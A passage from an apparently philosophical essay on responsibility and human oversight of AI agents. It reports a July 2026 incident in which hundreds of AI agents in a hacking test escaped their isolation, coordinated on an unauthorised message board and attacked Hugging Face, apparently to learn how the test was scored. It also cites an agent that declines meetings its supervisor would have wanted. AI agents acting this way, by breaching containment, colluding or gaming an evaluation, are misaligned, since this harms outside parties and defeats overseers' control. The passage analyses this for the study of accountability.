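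*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. The agent declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, which she would never have wanted. The agent tracks her proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, but not her distal reasons, which include her plans, values and professional duties. If she had to approve every message, there would be no point in having the agent.

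One proposal is that an AI agent's supervisor set out beforehand, in a "normative agenda", the reasons the agent should track. The agenda covers what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then regularly inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. The proposal also answers Herman Veluwenkamp's worry about whose reasons a system tracks, given that some moral reasons apply to everyone. The agenda contains the reasons that apply to her as a supervisor and a member of her institution, so it is clear who has to answer for what the agent does.

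Baum and colleagues hold that the person who writes an AI agent's agenda and inspects its results is strictly answerable for any harm it does, even if she did everything right. She is open to blame only if she was careless in writing the agenda or inspecting the results. If the technology failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the company that provided it is answerable too. Baum and colleagues recognise that written agendas and regular inspections could give only the appearance of control. They also hold that people shouldn't deploy a high-risk agent if current technology doesn't allow this kind of oversight, which is a more demanding conclusion than their discussion of answerability first suggests.

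### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI described this in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave further details in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

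On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the agents would be responsible for the intrusion only if they acted from mechanisms that were their own and that were receptive to some moral reasons. About 500 agents didn't join. If some of them held back because the attack was wrong, and they ran on the same model as the others, that would be evidence that the model can respond to a moral reason. But they may have been busy with something else, and the numbers don't show why they stayed out. The agents' interest in the scoring fits Spizzirri's suspicion that trained systems care about the reward. That interest alone wouldn't excuse them, since we blame a student who breaks into an office to find out how the examiner awards marks. Ownership is the greater obstacle to holding them responsible, because nothing in these findings shows that the agents regarded themselves as fair targets of anyone's resentment.

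Matthias's argument implies that nobody is responsible for the intrusion itself if nobody could control or predict it. He could still hold OpenAI responsible for running the test without adequate precautions. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* supports a stronger verdict. Depending on what they could have foreseen, those who decided to run the test are candidates for blame for the intrusion, as the driver with epilepsy is for the cyclist's injury. People have little reason to isolate agents in a hacking test unless the agents might do harm outside it, so an attack on an outside company looks like a foreseeable kind of accident. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that hundreds of agents would organise it together. As with Jeff, who became a jerk at fifteen, the verdict depends on how broadly we describe the outcome. Here the broad description, an attack on an outside company,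 seems fair because that is what the isolation was meant to prevent.

On Kiener's account, the people who trained the agents, designed the test and built the isolation are all answerable to Hugging Face if their work contributed to the intrusion, whether or not any of them was careless. OpenAI's report is part of such an answer. If a weakness in Hugging Face's own security contributed, his conditions may imply that its staff owe their users an answer too, although they were also victims. This is less harsh than it may sound, because owing an answer is not the same as being to blame.

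The intrusion was also a failure of meaningful human control. OpenAI had a reason to keep its agents out of other companies' systems, and the behaviour of about 700 of them didn't track that reason. It is doubtful that anyone satisfied the tracing condition, because the company took a week after the attack ended to find out that its own agents were behind it. Baum and colleagues would call the agents' behaviour a compliance failure, for which the provider must answer. If staff had neglected to inspect what the agents were doing, they would call that a failure of inspection and a ground for blame. OpenAI both provided and used the agents, so it can't shift responsibility to anyone else. But Baum and colleagues consider only individual people who supervise agents, and leave out cases in which agents interact with one another or the supervisor is an institution. Both were true here, so their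 categories apply only by analogy.

These accounts differ on whether anyone is to blame for the intrusion, but on all of them people at OpenAI may bear some responsibility. The principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) does not rule this out, because even if training had left the agents no alternative, the people who chose the training, the test and the precautions presumably had several alternatives.
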